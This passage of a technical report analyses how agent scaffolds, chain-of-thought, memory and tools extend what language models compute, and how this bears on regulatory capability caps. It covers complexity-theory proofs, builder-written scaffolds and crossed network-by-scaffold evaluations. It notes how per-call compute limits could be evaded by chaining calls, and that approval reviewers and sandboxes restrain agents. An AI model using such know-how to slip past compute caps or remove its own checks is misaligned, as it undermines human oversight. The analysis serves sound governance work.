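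Human helpers range from people who approve every request to people who do the difficult thinking. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Rombaut's taxonomy of coding agents, distinguishes agents by what controls the loop: the user in Aider, the scaffold in AutoCodeRover and the language model in OpenHands. One way to measure how much a person contributes is to replace them with someone who approves everything and see how much worse the results get. If they get much worse, the person supplied some of the skill, and a test with an expert in that role would overstate what the aggregate can do alone.

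### When a strong model writes the scaffold

Much of the computation behind a scaffold may take place before anyone uses it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a strong model, the builder, write a scaffold for a weaker one, the target, without changing the target's weights. The test consisted of 3,900 questions from four theory-of-mind benchmarks, which ask what the characters in a story believe or want.

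The builder received 195 labelled questions of the same kinds and could try out its scaffold on them. It could write prompts, checks or ordinary code that answered questions without calling the target. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the hidden test. The researchers did this 72 times, 57 with GPT-5.4-mini as the target and 15 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Set-up | Average accuracy on the four benchmarks |
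|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, a stronger model, alone | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with scaffolds it wrote itself | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, mean of all 57 runs | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with scaffolds by GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with the best single scaffold | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

All 57 scaffolds scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini alone. The choice of builder made the most difference, with average accuracy ranging from 56.3% for Grok 0.1 to 87.5% for GPT-5.5. More reasoning by the builder also helped. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the builder, accuracy rose from 71.1% at the lowest reasoning setting to 79.3%, 80.7% and 85.6% at the highest. Neither the number of trials on the practice questions (a correlation of 0.17 with final accuracy) nor the coding program the builder worked in made much difference.

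The better scaffolds tended to take work away from the target. In the runs that recorded how each answer was reached, the share of questions answered by code alone correlated with accuracy at 0.72, although one scaffold by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 87.0% with code answering fewer than half the questions. Scaffolds with code to handle negation, such as questions asking for the *least* likely goal, were 9 points more accurate than those without it. Scaffolds that forced the target to write a chain-of-thought were less than one point more accurate, and those that used a second pass to verify answers were 9.7 points less accurate, though only seven scaffolds did this. These comparisons don't establish causes, because stronger builders may have preferred certain techniques.

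The remaining failures were mostly in questions that are hard to reduce to rules. The eight strongest scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini corrected 83% of its original mistakes on average and made 7% of its correct answers wrong. In one benchmark, accuracy was 99.9% on questions with no nested beliefs but 70.0% at the deepest level, where a question asks what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on. Deception in the story lowered accuracy further. The scaffolds also had trouble inferring a character's goal from a series of ambiguous actions.

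Gemini 3.5 Flash gained less, rising from 76.1% to 87.1%, and nearly all of the gain came from the benchmark that was easiest to turn into code. Every builder also lowered its score on at least one benchmark. Qian and colleagues conclude that scaffolds mainly recover abilities that the target already has but doesn't use reliably.

That conclusion can't hold for all the runs. In one of them, Opus 4.7 had found a method in advance and written it into about a thousand lines of Python. That code answered practically every question and scored 87.9%. GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing during the test, so the score can't reflect its latent ability. Qian and colleagues' other description, that scaffolding "reallocates" reasoning capability, fits this case much better.

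In a separate experiment, Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete programs for playing 16 one-player games, revising them up to 256 times. The programs then played without any language model and earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 did better in five games, the programs did better in three, and they tied in eight, so neither was clearly better. But the programs cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

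For a capability bound, the capability belongs to the aggregate, because a program that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous whoever wrote it. For accounting, the builder matters too. Under Aguirre's rule, the compute used to train the builder model and to write the scaffold is part of the Output Compute of every later answer. Casper and colleagues also include the creation of scaffolding in their definition of development. A regulator who looked only at the weights and run-time compute would see the Opus scaffold as a small model with a short program attached. Since a scaffold of this kind is only a small set of files, people could go on using it after losing access to the model that wrote it.

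### A completed list for a coding agent

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them for coding, and sorts it into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, the coordination of sub-agents, and ways to add extensions. Some of these can be tiny or absent. Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code, a single tool and no sub-agents. Its reported results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the results were obtained with different models and at different dates.

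The list below is for an agent modelled on OpenAI's Codex, with sub-agents like those in Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex has a memory that the agent maintains between sessions, and a language model that reviews requests for approval. The web search and test suite are additions for the kind of bug-fixing task described earlier.

| Part | Where its state is | Where its computation happens | Effect of removing it | Who supplied the skill | Network or surroundings |
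|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model file | Network | No agent | The developer, through training | Network |
| Chain-of-thought | Text in the prompt | Network | Worse results on hard tasks | Training | Text: surroundings; skill in using it: network |
| Fixed prompt and settings | Configuration files | Network reads the prompt; software applies the settings | Different behaviour, less knowledge of the task | The prompt's author, human or model | Surroundings |
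| Loop and context management | Conversation log | User's machine; network for written summaries | Agent stops after one step or fills its context window | Programmers, sometimes with a model | Surroundings |
| Memory between sessions | Stored notes | Network writes and reads them | Earlier work lost | The network, in earlier sessions | Surroundings |
| Command line and file editor | Files on the machine | Ordinary processor | Agent can only suggest changes | Programmers | Surroundings |
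| Test suite (verifier) | Project files | Ordinary processor | Harder to tell good fixes from bad | The project's programmers, or the agent | Surroundings |
| Web search | Search index and web pages | Search company's servers | Agent relies on the weights and local files | Search engineers and page authors | Surroundings |
| Sub-agents using the same network | A separate prompt for each copy | Same network, run again | Less work done in parallel | Same training | Copies: surroundings; weights: counted once |
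| Approval reviewer | Its own prompt and weights | Another model call | More actions go ahead, including harmful ones | The reviewer's developer | Surroundings; separate weights need their own entry |
| Sandbox and permission rules | Configuration files | Operating system | Agent can reach more files and connections | Programmers | Surroundings |
| Plugins and skills | Downloaded text and code | Network, ordinary processor or outside servers | Specialised abilities lost | Outside authors, or a model | Surroundings |
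| User | The user's memory | None that is digital | Depends on how much the user contributes | The user | Outside the aggregate, but recorded |

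## Why repeated calls and written notes extend what a network can compute

The scaffold of a coding agent can be very simple. Mini-SWE-Agent has about a hundred lines of code, which mostly pass text back and forth and do negligible computation compared with the billions of operations in one pass of a large network. Someone setting a capability limit might therefore see little reason to include such code.

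A loop lets a network run repeatedly, and written notes let each run continue from where the last one stopped. Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. If some widely believed conjectures in the field are true, a network with both a loop and notes can solve problems that no network of the same design could solve reliably in one pass, however well it is trained.

### Four classes of problem

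The theory deals with problems whose inputs can have any length, *n*, and describes how fast the work of solving them grows with *n*. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, bounds it.

Two of the classes are about circuits, which are diagrams of simple gates wired together without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another.

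- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with polynomial size and a depth that stays the same however long the input gets. Looking up one entry in a table is in AC⁰.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These circuits can count and take averages, still in a fixed number of stages.
- NL contains the problems that a program can solve with only enough memory to point at a few places in the input, provided that it may guess and that one lucky series of guesses counts as success. An example is finding out whether a series of one-way streets leads from one address to another. The program only has to remember where it is and guess the next turn.
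- P contains everything that an ordinary program can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

Each class contains the ones before it. Researchers have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than TC⁰, because AC⁰ circuits cannot compute a majority. They believe that the later classes differ too, but nobody had proved even that TC⁰ differs from P when Kolaitis and Sengupta surveyed the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* in August 2026.

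### What one pass can do

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. At every position in the text, a layer first takes a weighted average of information from other positions, a step called attention, and then does a small fixed calculation on the result. The number of layers doesn't depend on the prompt, though a longer prompt means more work within each layer. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives 32 layers as typical of a small model and 80 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

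A small circuit of fixed depth can compute each operation in a layer, and averaging over *n* positions is the operation that needs majority gates. Connecting these circuits in the order of the layers gives one circuit for the whole pass. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of this circuit is also fixed, and a single pass therefore lies within TC⁰.

The argument assumes that the network stores each number with roughly log₂ *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, which is 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. That is enough to tell positions apart and average over them. Unlimited precision would make the network much more powerful, but real chips use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single pass with a fixed number of bits is limited to AC⁰, so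 it can't tell whether a long enough string contains an odd number of 1s.

### What a chain-of-thought adds

When a network writes a token and reads it back, the result of one pass becomes an input to the first layer of the next. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero. A network with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore do a calculation with far more than 32 dependent steps.

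The proof starts with any circuit of *T* gates, numbered so that each gate uses only earlier results. The chain-of-thought lists the gate values, one per token. At each step, attention fetches the values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer computes the AND, OR or NOT. After *T* tokens, the network has evaluated the whole circuit.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives both upper and lower bounds for the same question. The table combines its results with the later improvement for short chains. The positive results hold for a slightly idealised transformer.

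| Length of the chain-of-thought for an input of length *n* | What the network can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Can also follow any machine with a fixed number of states |
| Proportional to *n*² | Can also decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

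Very short chains of thought don't extend what a network can compute, because a circuit can try all of them at once. Suppose the input has 1,024 symbols and the network writes log₂ 1,024 = 10 tokens, each a 0 or a 1. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can include a separate copy of the network for each, check them all in parallel and keep the one the network would have written. With 1,024 tokens there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible chains, too many for a circuit to include a copy for each.

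Small trained networks behave much as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues trained transformers to track five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Without a chain-of-thought, the networks were right about 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With a chain that recorded the arrangement after each step, even shallow networks learned the task. A third group was trained with the same intermediate arrangements but couldn't read them back while computing. It did much worse than the networks with a chain, so the extra training information can't explain the gain.

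The content of the notes matters too. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model had to write a row of dots, as long as its usual reasoning, before answering. It did no better than a model that answered immediately. The dots took as many steps as the reasoning but carried no intermediate results.

### One network that can run any program

A prompt can turn one fixed network into a general-purpose computer. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, constructed a transformer that uses only 23 kinds of token. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions move along a tape, write a bit, or jump to another instruction depending on the current bit. The network records each instruction in its chain-of-thought as it carries it out, and works out what is on the tapes from that record. For every function that a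 computer can compute, there is a prompt that makes this network compute it. A program that takes *t* steps on a standard theoretical machine needs on the order of *t* log *t* tokens, which is fairly efficient.

Qiu and colleagues' universality result uses weights chosen by hand, so it does not show that training would find them. It also assumes that the chain-of-thought can be as long as the program requires, that the network can always access all of it, and that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the length of the chain. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that this setup describes a family of ever larger models, not any model in use. A real network has a fixed context window and fixed precision. Once the text outgrows the window, the scaffold has to select what the network receives next.

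How the scaffold stores text between calls can matter more than the network. If it replaces old text with a summary of fixed size, the aggregate of network and scaffold can do only what a machine with a fixed number of states can do, so it can't, for example, check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. If the scaffold keeps the text in a queue, with the network reading from the front and adding to the back, the aggregate is as powerful as a computer whose memory is proportional to the length of the input. If the network can write to an outside memory and read from it, the aggregate can be universal. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) similarly proves that the length of the context window determines the class of solvable problems, as memory size does for an ordinary computer.

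Coding agents such as Codex summarise their history but also save files, so the first of these limits doesn't apply to them. Cui and colleagues add that a scaffold that can run Python programs is universal whatever network is inside it. Universality alone is therefore not alarming, since every laptop is universal too. A capability limit should be concerned with what the network's skill makes possible when it can be called repeatedly and keep notes.

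### Finding a route with yes-or-no answers

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives an example in which the network does almost no computation in each call. The task is to decide whether a route leads from one point to another in a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. The network only outputs whether a direct link exists between two given points. The scaffold keeps a visited list of the points reached so far and a frontier of those reached in the latest round.

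Six points, A through F, have the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→A, D→F and E→F, and the task is to determine whether a route leads from A to F. In each round, the scaffold has the network check for links from each frontier point to each unvisited point.

| Round | Frontier | Calls to the network | Links found | Visited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | A→B, A→C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C | 6 | B→D | A, B, C, D |
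| 3 | D | 2 | D→F | A, B, C, D, F |
| 4 | F | 1 | None | A, B, C, D, F |

F is on the visited list, so a route exists. The search also showed that no route leads to E. The visited list kept it from looping from A to C and back. The search took 14 calls, and a graph with *N* points never takes more than *N*². The notes need only three bits per point (one each for the visited list, the frontier and the next frontier), plus a few counters.

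Each call is a table lookup, which is in AC⁰. Finding the route is much harder, because every problem in NL can be rewritten as a route-finding problem. The points stand for the possible states of a program's memory, and the links for the moves the program can make. An AC⁰ circuit can do the rewriting.

The theorem of Gai and colleagues follows from this. A scaffold that can look up single links can decide in polynomial time whether a route exists, using at most *N*² calls and memory proportional to *N*. But if NL is not contained in TC⁰, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can decide this for all graphs, either in one pass or with a chain-of-thought of logarithmic length. If one could, putting the rewriting circuit in front of it would solve every problem in NL within TC⁰, which contradicts the assumption. If NL turned out to lie within TC⁰, this proof would not separate the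 scaffold from the transformer.

The example models reasoning: the points are partial solutions, and a link means that one follows from another. If the links were listed in a table, an ordinary program could find the route without a neural network. But no table lists whether one line of a proof follows from the line before, so the scaffold needs the network's judgement. That judgement can be wrong, whereas the theorem assumes that every answer is right. A network that is wrong 1% of the time would make about ten mistakes in a thousand calls, and a single false link can lead the scaffold to report a route that doesn't exist.

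### Training a network to do without its scaffold

If the scaffold adds something that one pass cannot do, it should be hard to train the same network to imitate it. Gai and colleagues tested this by recording a network working inside a scaffold, then training a "student" on the records to produce the whole search without the scaffold.

The first experiments used tiny transformers of about 680,000 parameters and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. The scaffold ran A*, a standard search method, and the network picked the two most promising moves from each position. The network and scaffold together solved 99% of ordinary test puzzles and 98% of a set weighted towards longer solutions. Students of the same size did far worse. Those trained from scratch did worse than the original network without a scaffold, and those that started from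 the original network did about as well as it had without one. More records, longer training and other mixtures of puzzles made little difference. A second scaffold, which backtracks when a verifier's score falls, produced the same pattern of results.

Three changes narrowed the gap, though not equally well:

- A larger student helped in every test. With the backtracking scaffold, the largest students overtook it. With A*, the gap fell from 65 points to 13, but no student closed it.
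- The simpler scaffold deleted the last four tokens whenever a verifier flagged a mistake in a string of nested brackets. A same-size student reached 97.0%, against 99.6% for the scaffold with a perfect verifier. But the network alone already scored 94.7%, so there was little to learn. On strings with a less familiar mix of brackets, the scaffold reached 87.3% and the best student 68%.
- The longer chain-of-thought gave the clearest result. On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a network that wrote only a few steps before answering fell far short of the same network in a scaffold. Its accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 written steps, and from then on it matched the scaffold.

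A repeat of the test used competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The scaffold arranged the calls in a tree. Calls at the lowest level wrote separate solutions, and each call above combined several of them into a new one. With 85 calls, the scaffold reached 43.6%, while student models that produced everything in a single output levelled off near 36%. Adjusting more of the small model's weights in training added only 2.2 points. A student with 4 billion parameters did better than the scaffold, but this doesn't prove that it had learned the search, because a larger model may simply be better at mathematics.

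Another test suggests a practical obstacle to training a student model to do a scaffold's work itself. With a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write proofs, trees of five to seven calls gave no clear gain over a single attempt. A tree of 40 calls did, but its full record ran to about 1.4 million tokens. That is more than five times the model's context window, so a student with the same window could not have read or written the whole record.

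These experiments fit the theory and rule out several simpler explanations, such as too little training data, but none of them proves that the theorem is the cause. Sokoban on 25 squares is a finite problem, so some large enough network could solve every case in one pass.

### Consequences for a cap

The most important resource is the number of steps the network takes in sequence, including both the tokens in a chain-of-thought and repeated calls by the scaffold. A limit on only one of these is easy to evade. If a rule allowed 1,000 tokens per call but any number of calls, a scaffold could save the results of each call and continue from them in the next, and ten calls would do much the same work as one chain of 10,000 tokens.

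The total number of tokens is a poor substitute for chain length. A thousand chains of 100 tokens and one chain of 100,000 have the same total, but the long chain can build on its own results for a thousand times as many tokens. *Let Me Think!* (2025) compares long chains with many short ones on a route-finding problem and finds that long chains use computation far more efficiently. Even on that problem, once the chains were long enough, running more of them in parallel became the better use of extra computation. The best mix may differ from problem to problem.

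The size of the notes also matters, because an aggregate that can retain only a fixed amount of information can distinguish only a fixed number of situations. But a memory limit would have to be very tight to have any effect. For a graph with a million points, the route-finding scaffold needs only about three million bits, or 375 kilobytes, while it might make up to a trillion calls. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) adds that how an agent accesses its memory matters too, because it can change how fast the work grows.

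By contrast, the scaffold's own code adds very little computation. Marking a point as visited takes a handful of operations, while the network call before it may take billions. Capping the code's length or computing time would therefore barely restrict the system. Tools are different, because a code interpreter can do a great deal of computation between two calls.

A proof that a problem lies outside TC⁰ means that every network of fixed depth fails on some input once the inputs are long enough, but it doesn't establish how long. For route-finding, failure could begin at a hundred points or at a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate that a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers can solve route-finding for *n* points in a single pass. With 32 layers that covers 128 points, and with 80 layers about 2.1 billion, so a large model might never reach the limit. But their construction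 also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, or about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points. Neither the layer count nor the token count describes what a real model can do.

Even if some set of weights could perform a task, training may not produce those weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites findings that leading models are almost perfect on small graphs, but that the task becomes harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grow. Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with small networks gave results close to the theory. On a task much like the shuffled cups, the networks needed about five more layers each time the sequence doubled in length, whereas doubling their width let them handle only about seven more tokens. It is still unclear whether such results apply to large trained models, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the two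 a central challenge for the field.

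## Measuring how much each part contributes

The theory of loops and notes explains why a scaffold can help a network, but not how much a particular scaffold adds on real work. Testers have to measure that, which is difficult because the value of each part depends on the others.

### Splitting the credit for a gain

Suppose a developer replaces an old network with a new one and also adds a scaffold. A tester runs all four combinations on the same 100 tasks and counts the successes. (The numbers are invented.)

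| | Alone | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 20 | 35 |
| New network | 40 | 70 |

The two changes together raise the score by 50 points, from 20 to 70. If the developer changes the network first, the new network adds 20 points and the scaffold then adds 30. If the developer adds the scaffold first, it adds 15 points and the new network then adds 35. Each part appears to contribute 15 points more when it comes second, because it is then used together with the other.

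The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts can be added. The network gets (20 + 35) ÷ 2 = 27.5 points and the scaffold gets (30 + 15) ÷ 2 = 22.5, which add up to 50.

This is a reasonable convention, but no split is uniquely correct. Compared with the old network alone, the new network adds 20 points and the scaffold adds 15. The other 15 points of the 50-point gain, called the *interaction*, appear only when both are present. The Shapley value gives half of them to each part, but nothing about the system requires an equal split. Removing parts from the finished system gives a different answer. The score falls by 30 without the scaffold and by 35 with the old network back in place, so the two losses add up to 65 points, more than the whole gain.

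Whether two parts interact can depend on the scale used. In this example the scaffold multiplies either network's score by 1.75, so the scaffold and the network don't interact when their effects are measured as ratios.

A cap should therefore be based on the score of the best combination, which here is 70. Suppose the capability limit is 65. A regulator who added the scaffold's 22.5 points to the new network's own 40 would expect a score of 62.5 and approve a system that is over the limit. Shares can help a regulator decide which part to examine first, but they don't show what the whole system can do.

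### The procedure

A real test extends the same design to more networks, scaffolds and tasks:

1. Fix the tasks, the scoring, the stopping rules and the computers that everything runs on.
2. Run every network in every scaffold.
3. Remove parts from the best combinations, one at a time and then in groups.
4. Give each combination the same run-time compute, or at least record how much it used.
5. Repeat every run several times.
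6. Report the best score and the interaction as well as the averages.

The minimum test is to run each of two networks with each of two scaffolds that differ in some way likely to matter, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

It's better to use several sets of tasks, because a scaffold's effect can change from one set to the next. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), an analysis of about 60,000 safety test results, found that the scaffold made little difference on average, but that the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was 3.2 times as large as the scaffold's average effect. The same scaffolds also need to be tested on more than one benchmark, because results from a single benchmark can't show whether a scaffold is good in general or just happens to suit that benchmark (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026).

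*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a standard way to break down the results of a crossed test:

score = overall average + network effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The network effect is a network's average over all scaffolds minus the overall average. The scaffold effect is likewise a scaffold's average over all networks minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a network-scaffold pair's average after subtracting the overall average and both effects.

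Zhang and colleagues ran three networks in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects. A fix counts if it passes tests that the agent can't see. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. They ran each combination of network and scaffold twice.

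| Success rate (%) | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The overall average score is 58.1. GLM-5.1 averages 0.1 points above that and the full scaffold 5.1 points above, so the pair should score about 63.2 if the two effects add up. It scored 65.5, which leaves an interaction of 2.3 points.

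Changing the scaffold moved a network's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the network within a scaffold moved the score by at most 5. Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of two networks in six of nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts, so more runs might well remove them.

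Very small tests measure a part's contribution less reliably. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three networks in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, once each. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points, a difference of only four tasks.

### Why published shares disagree

Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than which of the best networks is used. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed public leaderboards and reached nearly the opposite result. Bulut used item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability together, from the record of which systems solved which tasks. Bulut's version treats a system's ability as the sum of a network effect, a scaffold effect and an effect specific to that combination of network and scaffold.

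The last row of the table below is a calculation from the nine averages that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Data | Networks and scaffolds | Network's share | Scaffold's share | Pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 111 and 65, mostly not crossed | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs only | 10 and 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 and 45 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
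| Zhang and colleagues | 3 and 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 networks appeared in only one scaffold. If a network and a scaffold occur only together, no statistical method can separate their effects on the scores. The second row uses only the 35 runs in which every network appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold was used with at least two networks. It is more reliable, but the sample is small, and the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, has many more runs of this kind.

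The remaining disagreement is mostly about which systems were in the sample. These percentages are shares of *variance*, which measures how widely scores are spread. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their success rates range from 0.4% to 79.2%. With networks that different, the network is bound to account for most of the spread. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three networks that were close together on a coding leaderboard. If they had added a network from 2023, the scaffold's share would have fallen sharply, even though the scaffolds did exactly what they did before. (Bulut also measures ability on a logarithmic scale, while the last row is in percentage points, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.)

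A share of variance is a poor basis for a cap because a regulator needs to know how many points a scaffold can add to a given network.

The choice of scaffolds matters just as much in these measurements. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents in a test framework called Corral. The tasks covered eight areas, including simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The networks' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the breadth of the task for 30.1% and the scaffold for 1.5%.

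The study rightly varied network and scaffold independently, but it tested only two, similar scaffolds. In one, the network wrote its reasoning and tool requests as a single stream of text, while in the other it made the requests in a structured format. Both had the same tools, which the study counts as part of the environment. The 1.5% result shows that this choice of format matters little, but the study didn't test what would happen if an agent lost its tools or memory.

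In another experiment from the same study, Ríos-García and colleagues copied steps from an earlier successful run into the agent's context before it started. On tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as building a model to predict a material's properties, one or two steps improved the results. On tasks where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, only a nearly complete solution helped. For those tasks, scaffolding with better starting instructions would probably not have made up for the network's weaknesses.

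Bulut's data also show how well a regulator could predict the success rate of an untested combination of network and scaffold. When the two had each appeared elsewhere in the SWE-bench data but never together, the prediction was off by 7.4 points on average. Averaging the same network's other runs did about as well, with an error of 7.2 points. So knowing the scaffold added almost nothing to the prediction in a typical case.

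Some pairs of network and scaffold still differ greatly from the typical case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of the tasks with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Bulut warns that none of the leaderboard effects is causal, because teams choose networks and scaffolds to go together. The data also need checking, because including two runs with faulty result files would have made the variance due to particular pairs more than five times as large.

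### How far one network's score can move

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled comparison of five networks, each in three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. Starace tested each combination on 139 questions from the two easier levels, with three attempts at each question, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

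The simplest scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the network alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the network served as a planner, an actor that carried out the steps, and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the network wrote a complete plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each network's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

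| Network | Level 1 | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The difference is largest for Opus at Level 2, where it answered 56% of questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. If the faulty runs count as wrong answers, that difference shrinks from 28 points to 14, because the fault mostly affected the two scaffolds with more structure.

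Starace predicted that stronger networks would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Claude models, this was true at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where Opus, the strongest, gained the most. A regulator therefore can't assume that scaffolding will stop mattering as networks improve. But GPT-5.5 barely changed at either level, so some scaffolds add very little to some strong networks.

Some of these differences come from a scaffold lowering the score. Haiku's 25-point difference at Level 1 is mainly due to the plan-first scaffold, with which it scored well below its results with the other two. The scaffolds also differed in their tools as well as in the structure of the loop. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two structured scaffolds have nearly equal gains for Opus. This could be because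 they share tools or because both begin with a plan.

The choice of scaffold can also affect *which* tasks a network solves. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source coding agents, all using GPT-4o, on 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147 problems, and the other four solved between 102 and 119 each. Together, the agents solved 184 different problems, but only 52 were solved by all five.

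Hao and colleagues conclude that even the best scaffold missed 37 problems that the network could solve. Some of this may be luck, since the comparison includes no repeat runs. If GPT-4o solves a problem half the time with any scaffold, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 97%, and the chance that all five succeed is only 3%. To separate luck from a real difference between scaffolds, a tester would have to run the best agent five times and count how many of the 184 problems it solved at least once.

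The 184 still matters for a capability limit, whatever the explanation, because anyone with a reliable verifier could run all five agents on each problem and keep whichever answer passed.

### Taking parts out

Crossed tests compare whole scaffolds. A removal test shows which parts of a scaffold do the work.

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Battery-Sim-Agent*, ran a removal test on an agent that calibrates a battery simulator. Some properties of a battery, such as the porosity of its electrodes, are hard to measure directly. The agent guesses their values, runs the simulator, compares the resulting curves with the target data and guesses again. The test covered eight cases with 15 rounds each and used the same 32-billion-parameter network, Qwen2.5-32B, throughout. Chen and colleagues then restored the full scaffold and tried smaller networks from the same family.

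| Set-up | Average error |
|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter network, full scaffold | 3.33% |
| Without expert knowledge about batteries | 5.44% |
| With a single error score instead of detailed feedback | 6.64% |
| Without memory of earlier rounds | 32.94% |
| 14-billion-parameter network, full scaffold | 4.02% |
| 7-billion-parameter network, full scaffold | 30.08% |

Removing the memory made the error almost ten times as large, and hurt performance slightly more than switching to a network less than a quarter of the size. But this result comes from only eight cases with one type of battery, and memory would matter much less in a single-step task.

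The 7-billion-parameter network did badly even with the full scaffold, including the memory that was essential for the large network. A regulator who tested only the small network might conclude that the scaffold was nearly useless.

Some agents do better with fewer tools. Zhang and colleagues cite a report from the software company Vercel that its agent completed 80% of its tasks with 15 tools and 100% after developers cut the number of tools to 2. A limit on the number of tools could make such a system more capable.

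### When the better scaffold also uses more computation

A scaffold that checks its work or tries again usually uses more run-time compute than one that doesn't. If it scores higher, the improvement might come from its design or simply from the extra compute. A limit on run-time compute would cover the gain if the design only provides a way to use more compute, but would miss part of it if the design gets more out of the same amount.

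Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, shows how hard it is to separate the two. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover. The score rewards completing levels in few actions. Rodionov ran four versions of an agent built on OpenAI's Codex:

- The plain version had general instructions and no special help with these games.
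- "Stop and report" differed only in an instruction to stop and report when unsure. A script then told the agent to carry on, without giving any advice.
- The third version also had a script that restarted a level after a failure.
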